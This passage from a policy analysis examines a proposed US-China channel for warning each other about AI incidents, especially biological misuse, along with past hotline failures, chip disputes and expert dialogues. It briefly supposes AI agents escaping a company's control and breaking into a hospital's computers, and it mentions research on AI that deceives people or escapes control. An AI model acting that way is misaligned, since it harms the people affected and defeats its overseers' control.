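6. Somebody acts. Only the Chinese authorities can visit the address or find out whether the user has ordered equipment. The Americans can ask the company to keep the account open for a few days so that the user doesn't get suspicious, but then the company is knowingly serving a possible terrorist. *No published rule:* whether the receiving government must investigate, and whether the sender should hold back in the meantime.

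7. The Chinese side reports what it found, or doesn't. If the user works for a state laboratory, Beijing has every reason to answer that there is nothing to worry about, and it has just learned that an American company can spot the laboratory's questions. *No published rule:* whether the sender gets an answer, and whether either government may make the case public.

The case could stop at the first or second step, before anyone has to trust a rival. A Chinese company could also report a user in the United States. American police would then need enough evidence to satisfy a judge, and a tip from the Chinese government might not be enough. If the user had downloaded an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, no developer would have seen the conversation or had anything to report.

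A short document could close most of these gaps. The two governments could name biological misuse as a reason for a warning, allow either side to send one voluntarily before any harm occurs, and agree on a form that gives the general type of danger, the dates, the probable location, the sender's confidence and the sender's request. The company would keep the conversation itself. Officials could then practise on an invented case like this one, which would probably expose problems that discussion alone would miss.

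The number of warnings should be manageable. Anthropic's five cases came from a period of about nine months. If that rate is typical, one large company would have six or seven cases a year, and only some would involve the other country.

### Does it matter that the channel restrains nothing?

AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that before the Washington summit, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too. He was also reluctant to add guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead. A critic can fairly say that the two governments agreed to contact each other after an accident because they would not agree to anything that might prevent one. The September texts do not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model or a military from putting AI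 into its warning systems.

All of this was also true of the hotline. The Soviet nuclear arsenal grew several times over in the two decades after 1963. The hotline was still worth having, because a message can prevent a war that would begin with a misunderstanding, and that danger is separate from the size of the arsenals.

The AI channel could do the same for a cyber incident. If agents from an American laboratory got into a Chinese hospital's computers, Chinese investigators would see an intrusion from American machines and have to guess who ordered it. If Washington told them within an hour that a company had lost control of its agents and was shutting them down, they could partly check this by watching whether the intrusion stopped. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that sharing observations and jointly monitoring such incidents would be an important starting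 point, though she expected limited results. Chris McGuire, who generally wants tougher agreements, said on a panel that the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear, but he also thought dialogue could help build confidence.

The objection is stronger for biological weapons. An explanation sent through the channel clears up confusion that AI has caused in a nuclear crisis, but a warning that a model has taught someone to make a pathogen comes after that person has learned how. The warning might still help police find the person before they act, which would be very valuable, but only safeguards can stop the model from helping in the first place. A government that presented the channel as its answer to AI and bioterrorism would be overstating what the channel can do.

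The two governments' position also contains a practical contradiction. According to Chen, both signed the Carolina Principles around the beginning of September, at a G20 meeting on innovation where the United States urged members to avoid creating rules for AI. The principles are meant to discourage AI-specific regulation, and requiring AI companies to report serious incidents would be such a regulation, though a modest one. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters that Chinese officials were already worried about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough. Without a reporting requirement, Washington could promise to warn Beijing only about incidents that American companies chose to disclose.

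## Why US-China channels have broken down, and what threatens this one

Either government could stop using the incident channel, even if it has clear rules and a staffed office in each capital. Under earlier US-China arrangements, Beijing suspended talks to punish Washington over Taiwan, a Chinese minister refused a call on a crisis line, and the two governments could not agree on whether China had kept a promise about hacking. The AI dialogue could fail in the same ways, and disputes about AI itself also threaten it.

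### Talks that Beijing suspended over Taiwan

In early August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, despite strong objections from Beijing. *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022), dated 5 August, lists eight measures China took in response. China cancelled three sets of military talks: between regional commanders, on defence policy, and on safety at sea under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. It also suspended climate talks and cooperation on drugs, transnational crime, legal assistance in criminal cases and the return of illegal immigrants. According to Wang's *China cancels range of US exchanges after slapping sanctions on Pelosi* (2022), American officials suggested that Beijing was overreacting, and the ministry then called its measures justified and not excessive.

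None of these subjects had anything to do with Pelosi's trip. Beijing probably chose them because Washington wanted the cooperation and would be hurt by losing it.

Two of the eight measures should worry anyone designing an AI channel. Godek and Elmgren propose modeling an AI incident body on the maritime agreement, partly because its meetings are narrow and practical, but Beijing still cancelled those meetings. Beijing also suspended legal assistance, which American police would need if an AI company traced a would-be bioterrorist to a Chinese city. The break was fairly short, since Biden and Xi announced in November 2022 that a range of the dialogues would resume, but someone might carry out a biological attack in less than three months.

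The second suspension concerned nuclear weapons directly. On 17 July 2024 Lin Jian, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, said China would hold off on a new round of arms control consultations because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists four arms packages that Washington had announced since the previous round in November 2023, together worth a little over $1 billion. Lin said China would keep communicating about arms control if the United States respected China's "core interests". The State Department replied that linking the two subjects "undermines strategic stability".

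Taiwan may not have been China's only reason for halting the talks. According to *Arms control consultations with US halted* (Wang, 2024), Lin was responding to press reports in which American officials said China had already declined another meeting. Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now researches AI policy, thinks China would rather catch up in nuclear weapons than negotiate limits while it is behind. A government that doesn't want a meeting can cancel it without losing anything and blame the other side.

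Beijing was selective about what it cut off. After the arms control talks stopped in July 2024, it agreed with Sullivan in August to hold a second round of AI talks at some point, and in November Xi accepted the Lima statement on human control over nuclear weapons. The AI dialogue is therefore probably safest while Beijing wants something from it, as it did in September 2026, when Chinese officials saw the talks as a major result for the coming summit.

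A much larger arms sale to Taiwan could test this. *Xi Comes to Washington* (Harding, 2026), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, reports that a White House review was holding up a package worth more than $14 billion. If Trump approves it, Beijing will have to decide which talks to suspend, and a new dialogue with no fixed meetings would be easy to put off.

Washington has cut contacts too. It discouraged the laboratory exchanges after the Cox Report of 1999, and in February 2023 it called off Secretary of State Antony Blinken's visit to China because of a Chinese balloon.

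### The call that a minister refused

The balloon had crossed the United States before an American fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February. Washington said it was spying, and Beijing said it was doing civilian weather research. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, over the Defense Telephone Link, a crisis line between the two militaries, but Wei declined. China's Defence Ministry said the American use of force had not created "the due atmosphere" for talks, according to *China rejects US call for phone talks* (Mo, 2023).

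The ministry confirmed that it had received the hotline request. The equipment worked, but Wei chose not to talk.

Under a 2008 agreement on the US-China military hotline, either side can request a joint call or video conference but may have to wait 48 hours or more for a reply, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023). David Sedney, who negotiated the agreement for the Pentagon, recalled that Chinese staff answered test calls and thanked the Americans for holiday greetings. When the Americans raised anything sensitive, the staff promised to check with their leaders, and then nothing happened.

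US-China channels also failed in earlier incidents. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft in 2001, President George W. Bush tried 12 times to reach his Chinese counterpart without success, Michael Green, then one of his Asia advisers, told The Christian Science Monitor for its article *US-China conundrum*. When Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in March 2009, the phone "just rang", according to a former Pentagon adviser, and about 24 hours passed before officials spoke.

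Americans who have dealt with China's military explain this in different ways. Green thinks Beijing doesn't want to make it easier for the United States to fly patrols near China, and prefers to keep the Americans nervous. Victor Cha of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, thinks nobody in the Chinese system wants to carry bad news to the top, and doubts that the silence is a tactic. Others point out that Chinese leaders decide slowly and collectively, so a general can't improvise on the telephone. Chinese leaders also suspect that Washington uses hotlines to avoid the consequences of a provocation.

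These are mostly American accounts of Chinese motives, and they have different implications for AI. If Cha is right, a line between technical staff with a standard form for each kind of incident could help, because sending or accepting a form would be routine. If Green is right, better procedures won't make Beijing answer a call it doesn't want to take.

Beijing did communicate about the balloon through its embassy instead, which complained to senior officials at the State Department and the National Security Council on 7 February, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A warning that took three days might reach the police in time if someone were still ordering laboratory equipment, but it would come far too late if AI agents had got into a hospital's computers.

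The AI channel would have a better chance if it carried written warnings, which a duty officer can acknowledge without committing a minister to a conversation. Beijing's response would also depend on the subject of the warning. Austin was calling about an American act that Beijing considered an attack, and an American message about escaped AI agents would also concern a problem that began in the United States. Beijing would have more reason to accept a warning that somebody in China may be planning a biological attack, because it would not put blame on either government.

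### A promise that depended on intent

In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would carry out or "knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors" (The White House, *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States*, 2015).

The wording left room for ordinary spying, which both governments do. It also meant that the same theft could be allowed or forbidden depending on its purpose. If hackers in China stole the design of a navigation chip from an American company to help a Chinese manufacturer, China would have broken its promise. It would not have broken it if they stole the design to help the Chinese army, even if the army later passed it to a manufacturer. The Americans can trace the break-in, but they can't easily prove what the hackers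 or their superiors intended.

The word "knowingly" caused a similar problem, because Beijing can say that it didn't know what a nominally private contractor was doing. The Strategist's *Careful what you wish for* (2018) discusses one such Chinese company, Boyusec, which seems to have worked for the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. The United States has also broken into foreign companies, including Huawei and the Brazilian oil company Petrobras, and can argue that its aims were not commercial, but Beijing could say the same about its own break-ins.

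By November 2018 Rob Joyce, an official at the US National Security Agency, thought China was violating the agreement, though he also called the question "not black and white" and said attacks had fallen "dramatically" since 2015 (Reuters' *U.S. accuses China of violating bilateral anti-hacking deal* (2018)). The next month the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with stealing data in association with China's Ministry of State Security. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said the alleged activity violated China's commitment (*Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*). China's Foreign Ministry replied that the government had never taken part in or supported the theft of trade secrets "in any way" (Fox Business' *China calls US arrogant and selfish after hacking indictment*).

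It is also hard to tell whether the agreement caused the fall in attacks. MIT Technology Review reports that a security firm tracking 72 groups linked to China saw a decline from mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. The Justice Department had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking that year, which may have contributed to the decline. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, noted a year after the agreement that the remaining attacks were more focused, and that Chinese hackers may have become stealthier or turned to other targets, such as Russia. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, which is a fair description of the ban, but the fall in attacks suggests that Chinese behaviour changed for a while.

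A promise not to "knowingly" let AI help terrorists would have the same defect. So would a promise to prevent "misuse", if one government saw a state laboratory's questions about a pathogen as defensive research and the other saw them as weapons work. The two governments would do better to promise things the other side can observe, such as acknowledging a warning within a day.

In the 2015 agreement, each side promised to answer requests for help with malicious hacking promptly and to report the results of its investigations "as appropriate". Ministers would meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well the two sides replied, and a hotline would handle problems with the requests. The September 2026 texts on AI contain nothing so specific. Copying these provisions from the 2015 agreement would make clear whether a government that warns of a biological plot can expect an answer.

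### Chips and the rule of November 2026

The dispute over chip exports is the one most likely to disrupt the AI dialogue. Washington has banned the export of high-end Nvidia chips to China since October 2022, to keep its lead in AI and prevent China's military from benefiting. Beijing wants the restrictions eased. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%.

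On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department released a rule to close a gap in the controls. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips had been renting time on them in data centres abroad. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that their chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The limit is the maximum output of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which takes the figure from TechCrunch. Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also require a licence, because American officials fear that buyers there will pass them on.

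The rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the summit (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). Xiao, the Tsinghua scholar, had asked in September for no new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. Xi met Trump despite the rule, and China's readout promised more cooperation on AI.

It is too early to conclude that the dialogue is safe. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, so the effects may not become clear until mid-February 2027. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), American officials will judge applications case by case. That leaves them free to be strict or lenient, so Beijing could offer progress on biological misuse in return for licences.

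The rule's authorship also complicates the talks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale sees this as a sign of disagreement inside the government over whether to issue the rule (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026)). The Treasury's role may matter more to the Chinese, because Bessent runs the department and leads the AI talks, so Chinese officials would be discussing biological weapons with the man whose department helped write the new chip controls.

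The day after the summit, Bessent said that competition would not affect the understanding on human involvement in military decisions, according to The Straits Times. But he also said that American companies had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A Chinese listener could easily conclude that Washington thinks AI safety requires China to stay behind.

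### Copied models and restricted models

Washington also accuses Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation. Bessent said on 21 July that the administration was finding evidence that Chinese developers had built models on American ones, according to Asia Times (2026). According to Xiao, the argument grew after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came surprisingly close to the best American ones. Bessent suggested sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of double standards and "AI hegemonism".

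Washington wants the copying of American models to stop, and Beijing wants its companies free from sanctions. If the United States sanctioned a developer such as Moonshot, its engineers could hardly join a meeting on how to test models for dangerous biology. American developers might not want them there either, since a detailed account of how a model handles dangerous questions would help someone trying to copy it.

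A mutual promise not to distil each other's models would be as hard to judge as the 2015 promise. A company that buys millions of answers from an American model could be running a customer service business or training a competing model, and the requests might look similar.

The suspicion is mutual. Xiao reports that a Chinese government database listed what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that the Chinese technology company Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude.

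In June 2026 Washington restricted foreign access to Anthropic's latest models. In the title of a 1 July commentary (listed by Tanner and colleagues), Kerry called the measure an "embargo" and warned that it damages the administration's hopes of exporting American AI. The security argument for such a restriction is reasonable, since Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. But the restriction makes joint testing even more lopsided, because Americans can already test open-weight Chinese models. Beijing wants equal treatment, so it could refuse to discuss test results on those terms or restrict its own models in response.

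### Who gets to lead

Both governments treat AI as a contest. Trump said in July that "whoever wins that race is probably going to win." Each side has also been gathering partners. Twenty-nine countries have signed the agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group with 24 signatories that aims to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other things AI depends on.

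Washington wants other countries to build on American technology, and Beijing wants a larger say in setting the rules. This rivalry could stall talks on weapons even if neither side formally withdraws. A leader who believes AI will decide which country dominates will look for a hidden disadvantage in every proposed safeguard. Either government may also prefer to announce measures against AI-assisted terrorism among its own partners, where it gets the credit.

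The wish to lead can also help, because a country that wants others to follow it has to look responsible. Xiao notes that the chair's statement at China's World AI Conference in July called for cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorists and extremists. Beijing would find it awkward to refuse to discuss the same subject with Washington.

### What the sceptics argue

American critics say Beijing gains from talking without acting. Kimmel, who favours talks, summarises their argument that long negotiations delay changes China doesn't want, while the meetings make China look like a responsible power. The two sides may also use the same words for different things. When Xi calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", he may mean protecting users from harm or protecting China's technology from foreigners. Harding says American officials should doubt whether promises they cannot verify or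 enforce will change what China does. He wants Trump to judge summits by which commitments China carries out, and to reject any agreement that weakens the chip controls.

Some evidence supports the critics. The United States came to believe that China had broken the 2015 promise, and Harding reports that China was slow to buy the soybeans it had agreed to in May. Trump called arms sales to Taiwan "a very good negotiating chip", and the $14 billion package was still under review in September, so summit diplomacy may well be delaying things that Washington would otherwise do. The criticism is weaker on chips. The administration tightened chip controls in the same week as a summit, so the AI dialogue evidently did not stop it from doing so.

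Kimmel accepts many of the complaints but argues that they don't rule out cooperation on dangers that affect both countries. The United States can prepare alone for subjects on which the two sides will never agree, such as censorship. His reply is convincing on terrorism, but it doesn't answer the worry that a government could use talks to hide its own weapons programme.

Chinese sceptics expect China to be the side that gains nothing. Chen Xia, a Shandong columnist quoted by Asia Times, predicted before the September summit that the talks would produce "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and no movement on technology or export controls. He thought that Trump wanted a success before the November midterm elections, and that US containment of China would become more obvious afterwards. He also thinks Washington is using the talks to promote global rules that would keep other countries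 permanently behind.

The first part of this prediction was nearly right. The September texts were modest and offered nothing on chips, and the new chip rule came out about two weeks after the elections. The timing doesn't prove that Washington had been waiting for the vote, because lawyers had long expected a rule on rented computing power, and allegations of spying connected with Nvidia had increased the pressure for one. But a Chinese reader who believed Chen in July would have little reason to change their mind.

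That still doesn't show that the danger is a pretext. Washington can want to slow China down and also fear a biological attack, and a pathogen released in China would harm people there whatever the Americans' motives. Beijing can judge each proposal by how much it would hurt Chinese companies. Comparing methods of testing models for dangerous biological capabilities would barely slow them, but a rule against releasing capable open-weight models would hurt them badly, so Beijing has good reason to examine that rule more closely. It could also make its own proposals. Xiao, who wants the dialogue to succeed, criticises her own side for not publishing a clear agenda, which leaves the Americans to propose most of the subjects.

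### Could chips go to a separate forum?

Kimmel proposes keeping export controls in the economic talks where the two governments already discuss them. Biological weapons specialists could then meet without spending half the day on Nvidia's chips. Officials might have avoided that problem in Geneva if they had agreed beforehand to keep the topics separate.

China has some reasons to accept. It would still have a place to complain, and neither side raised a grievance about chips in the September texts on the AI dialogue. Xiao's request is also fairly modest, since she asks Washington to avoid adding restrictions just before a meeting rather than to lift the existing ones.

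But Beijing would be giving up leverage. If Washington wants to talk about biological misuse more than Beijing does, linking that subject to chips is one of the few ways Beijing can get American officials to listen to its concerns about chips. A separate forum for chips is worth little to China if American officials only refuse its requests there. The new Board of Trade doesn't look promising as that forum, because the tariff cuts Washington has discussed for it cover non-strategic goods, and Harding wants any such body to leave American export controls untouched. Bessent also leads both the trade talks and the AI talks, so there would be little separation in practice.

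Beijing would probably accept a separate agenda for chips if the Americans were willing to discuss individual licences there. It is unlikely to promise never to cancel a meeting over a new chip rule or an arms sale to Taiwan, since it has used suspensions as a punishment for years. A narrower promise seems more realistic, under which duty officers would keep passing on warnings about AI incidents even when ministers stopped meeting.

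## Unofficial talks between experts

The two governments held no formal talks on AI between the Geneva meeting of May 2024 and the dialogue that Trump and Xi approved two years later, but experts outside government kept meeting. One of the oldest series of these talks, between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, held its ninth round three months before the Geneva meeting and had reached its 14th by June 2026.

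People who take part in these talks often say that they prepare the ground for governments. This claim is hard to check, because the meetings are private and officials rarely explain where they got an idea. The question matters particularly for biological weapons, because the experts have written about AI and biology in some detail, while the official texts of 2026 don't mention the subject.

### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

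In July 2019 Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) held a conference session on AI. Brookings then approached the centre's chair, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, about a regular dialogue. Xiao Qian, who has taken part from the start, gave this account at a public event in January 2025 (Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025)). The teams met in Beijing in October 2019 and in Munich in February 2020, then by video during the pandemic. Two private bodies, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, have paid for the talks.

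The participants are mostly academics and former officials. John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, led the early rounds with Fu. By 2025 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, headed the American team. Xiao said she could draw on more than 20 Chinese experts, who also meet among themselves between rounds.

Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos for the other. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, thinks the most useful ones described how AI systems fail. A country that believes its rival doesn't understand the dangers will expect the rival to rush unsafe systems into its military, and will be tempted to do the same. A memo showing that the rival's experts do understand them weakens that excuse. The memos can only partly solve this problem, because the experts don't decide what their militaries deploy.

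Jacquelyn Schneider, who designs war games at the Hoover Institution in California, introduced short scenarios and later full games, in which Americans and Chinese played on the same team. In one kind of game, an AI system makes a mistake during a conventional war and the players try to prevent escalation. She wrote her scenarios so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and she found that each side's choices showed what it feared most.

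The teams also compiled a glossary. In Munich in February 2024, they discussed their first six terms, which included "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". They compared the definitions each government had already published rather than trying to write shared ones, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Officials preparing for the Geneva talks a few months later also planned to discuss what each country meant by "risk" and "safety".

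The talks revealed disagreement about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses human thinking. At the 2025 event, Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity specialist from Shanghai, said he didn't believe current methods would lead to AGI. Dong Ting of Tsinghua said that Chinese companies concentrate on practical products, partly because they need to make money quickly. Xiao added that Chinese experts argue fiercely about AGI among themselves. These views help explain why Chinese officials in Geneva treated runaway AI as an academic worry, though all three spoke before the models of 2026 existed.

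### Its work on nuclear command and control

The dialogue has published little about nuclear weapons. *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) was the first public account, after 15 months of confidentiality. It reported that the teams wanted AI-enabled weapons to comply with international law and operate under human oversight, but their agreed points didn't mention nuclear weapons. By April 2024, Brookings had reported a common understanding that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons and take responsibility for it.

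Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the Tsinghua centre, goes further in the Chinese team's June 2026 collection, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues). He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and control is unrealistic, and that the two countries should also consider AI's possible benefits there. He wants them to divide nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into separate steps, identify the risks at each one and then agree on red lines. This approach would cover detection, analysis and advice, which the Lima statement on human control leaves out.

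Sun also wants other nuclear powers to adopt the Lima principle. Russia would probably be the hardest to persuade, since it opposed similar language in international bodies, as Sullivan recalls. Sun's proposals are one scholar's views, and the American team hasn't endorsed them.

### Biological misuse in the 2026 report

In January 2026, members of both teams published a set of essays on how terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors might misuse AI. Kyle Chan of Brookings wrote the main essay, building on remarks Kahl had made at a recent session. His colleague Michael O'Hanlon and two Chinese participants, Qi Haotian and Zheng Lefeng, replied to it.

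Chan lists seven kinds of misuse in *AI risks from non-state actors* and finds biological weapons particularly worrying. He argues that AI tools without good safeguards could guide an untrained person through much of the work. He worries too that an attacker could make a pathogen more dangerous with the specialised design tools that researchers use to develop treatments. He also thinks AI could help attackers spread a pathogen, which is otherwise a major obstacle.

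Chan reports no experiment of his own. His claim that AI can help unsophisticated groups develop weapons "at an expert level" goes well beyond what the 2025 laboratory trial of novices found. His worry about specialised tools is easier to defend, and Stanford biologist Drew Endy shares it.

Chan wants the two countries to do three things:

- Agree on common limits to what AI models will tell users about cyberattacks, chemical weapons and biological weapons.
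- Share information about people who try to misuse models, including examples of their questions and the answers they received.
- Set up emergency lines, partly in case a terrorist group attacks one country and makes the attack look as if it came from the other.

The Chinese authors largely agree with Chan about the danger. Qi argues that the danger depends on what AI is combined with, and that biological design tools are most dangerous where laboratories have weak oversight, materials cross borders easily and people share practical know-how online. That is a good reason to work on laboratories and suppliers as well as models. As early steps, he suggests that both countries adopt basic limits on models' chemical and biological answers in parallel, and that regulators and researchers hold limited technical exchanges.

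But Qi doesn't want broad restrictions on the spread of AI, which he thinks would hold back poorer countries. Zheng also wants to keep the most dangerous capabilities from third parties without either country restraining the other's AI development. He thinks a bilateral deal wouldn't be enough, because attackers would look for the least regulated system in the world. Their position is harder to maintain when a measure against terrorists also restricts ordinary users, as a limit on releasing open-weight models would.

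O'Hanlon is more pessimistic than the other three. He points out that laboratories and computers are harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, which require large, distinctive sites, and that governments have never managed to create a verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention. He supports screening the people who use advanced DNA synthesis tools, but doubts that such measures will be enough while the major powers use new technology against each other. He ends by urging China and Taiwan to find a way to coexist.

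### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are mainly computer scientists, and they come from more than two countries. According to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, four of them convened the first meeting near Oxford in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both of Tsinghua. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

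The statement that deals most directly with weapons came from the second meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The participants listed "red lines" that AI should never cross. The one on weapons, reproduced in DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’*, is that no AI systems should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass ..." or "violate the biological or chemical weapons convention".

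This wording is strict about what AI may do, but it doesn't define "substantially" or name a baseline, so a developer could argue that its model adds little to what a textbook already offers. It also refers to designing weapons, but an attacker may need more help obtaining materials or making laboratory procedures work. The term "actors" is useful because it includes governments as well as terrorists.

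Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* lists Yao from China, Russell from the United States, and Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who both work in Canada, among the signatories. Xue Lan, a governance expert at Tsinghua, also took part, as did HongJiang Zhang and Huang Tiejun, the founding and current chairmen of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*). Chinese government officials attended as well, which Digital Watch's *Western and Chinese researchers identify ‘red lines’ to prevent AI existential risks* took as a hint of official support. That may be right, but officials also attend meetings to listen or to monitor the speakers.

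In Venice in September 2024, the scientists called AI safety a "global public good" (Tsinghua University's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024)). They warned in general terms that malicious use of AI or loss of human control over it could be catastrophic for humanity, as Futurism reported. The next meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, focused on AI systems that deceive people or escape their control (IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*).

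The scientists returned to weapons at their fifth meeting, in London in April 2026. They called on states to recognise the spread of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat and to commit to working together to prevent it. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), they predicted that within a year non-state actors with minimal technical skill would gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states now have. They thought biological misuse was "not far behind". Their priorities included stronger safeguards on the most advanced models and better ways of testing them.

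The Beijing statement set rules for AI systems, while the London statement calls on governments to act against the people who might misuse them. The London statement is more practical because diplomats can do more with a request for coordinated prevention than with rules for AI systems. But its focus on cyberattacks and biology leaves out nuclear weapons, which the Beijing statement covered. The prediction about cyberattacks should be testable by spring 2027, but the one about biology has no date, so it will be much harder to prove wrong.

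### Talks closer to the governments

Some unofficial meetings include serving officials. On 25 August 2026, Chinese government agencies, local authorities and think tanks met American participants in Beijing for the third round of a Track 1.5 dialogue that began in 2023. The American participants included the Asia Society, a non-profit organisation. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026), which relies on Chinese state television, lists AI, trade and political trust among the subjects. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who attended, wrote that the two sides had discussed guardrails for AI, according to Chen.

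Neither Rudd's remark, as Chen relays it, nor the MLex summary specifies which guardrails the participants discussed or whether biological weapons came up. The summary mentions Chinese government agencies but no American ones, so more Chinese than American officials may have attended. The timing was useful because the governments were then preparing for official AI talks in September.

Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, was more directly involved in those preparations. One anonymous source told Chen that Mundie was an important go-between who sounded out Chinese counterparts on American proposals for the dialogue. He also co-chairs an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI.

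A go-between lets a government find out whether an idea would be welcome without formally proposing it. If the Chinese object, Washington can drop the idea without either side having to admit to a refusal. But the Chinese may not know which proposals have the president's support and which are Mundie's own, and a misunderstanding could be hard to trace if nobody keeps a record. Critics of the talks could also use Mundie's past work at Microsoft against him. Reuters has reported that the company's relationship with Beijing was among the deepest of any foreign technology company in China.

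### Did governments take up the experts' ideas?

Human control over nuclear weapons is the best candidate for an idea that moved from unofficial talks into an official text. The public record runs as follows:

- In December 2020, Fu and Allen published the teams' first agreed points, none of which concerned nuclear weapons.
- In 2022, the United States, Britain and France jointly promised to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.
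- In April 2024, Brookings reported that the American and Chinese experts shared an understanding on the same point.
- In summer 2024, Tarun Chhabra, who had led the American delegation in Geneva, said it was "long-stated U.S. policy" to keep autonomous systems away from launch decisions (GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment*). He wanted all countries to agree to this.
- In September 2024, China declined to sign a text on human control at a summit on military AI (Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024)).
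- In November 2024, Biden and Xi endorsed the principle in Lima.

The experts published their understanding seven months before the presidents' statement, in similar language, but that doesn't show that one led to the other. The American government already held this position and didn't need Brookings to suggest it. China was the country that changed its position, so if the dialogue had any influence, it was probably on Beijing. Fu and her colleagues were well placed to tell officials that China would give up little by making such a statement, but no Chinese official seems to have said publicly that they did.

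Participants differ in how much they credit the talks for the presidents' decision. At the 2025 event, Kahl said that the experts had found agreement on the principle and were proud that the presidents had endorsed it, which is accurate and doesn't quite claim credit. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* goes further and describes the dialogue's five years of discussions as the groundwork for the decision. Andrew Forrest, who founded the Minderoo Foundation, said at the 2025 event that the progress had come from the glossary.

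Forrest's version is unlikely. None of the six terms that the teams discussed in February 2024 was specifically nuclear, and they didn't publish the glossary until August. The governments' negotiations over the statement must have begun well before then. Sullivan calls Track 2 talks valuable but no substitute for direct contact between governments, and he doesn't credit them with the Lima wording. As a former official, though, he has reason to present the agreement as his own government's work.

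*Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue helped lay the groundwork for the 2024 Geneva meeting, and China-US Focus has published a similar view. Fu and Allen had called for official talks as early as 2020. But Ryan Hass, a Brookings scholar who takes part in the dialogue, called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" in a Brookings podcast and said the two sides had arrived with different expectations about the agenda. That mismatch did the meeting the most damage, and any groundwork the experts laid did not prevent it.

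The incident channel of September 2026 resembles the emergency lines Chan proposed in January. The resemblance is weak evidence that the proposal influenced the two governments, because rival governments have used such lines since 1963 and the attack on Hugging Face had just given officials a separate reason to want one. The texts the two governments published in May and September do not include Chan's proposed common limits on AI answers about biology or the Beijing red line on weapons.

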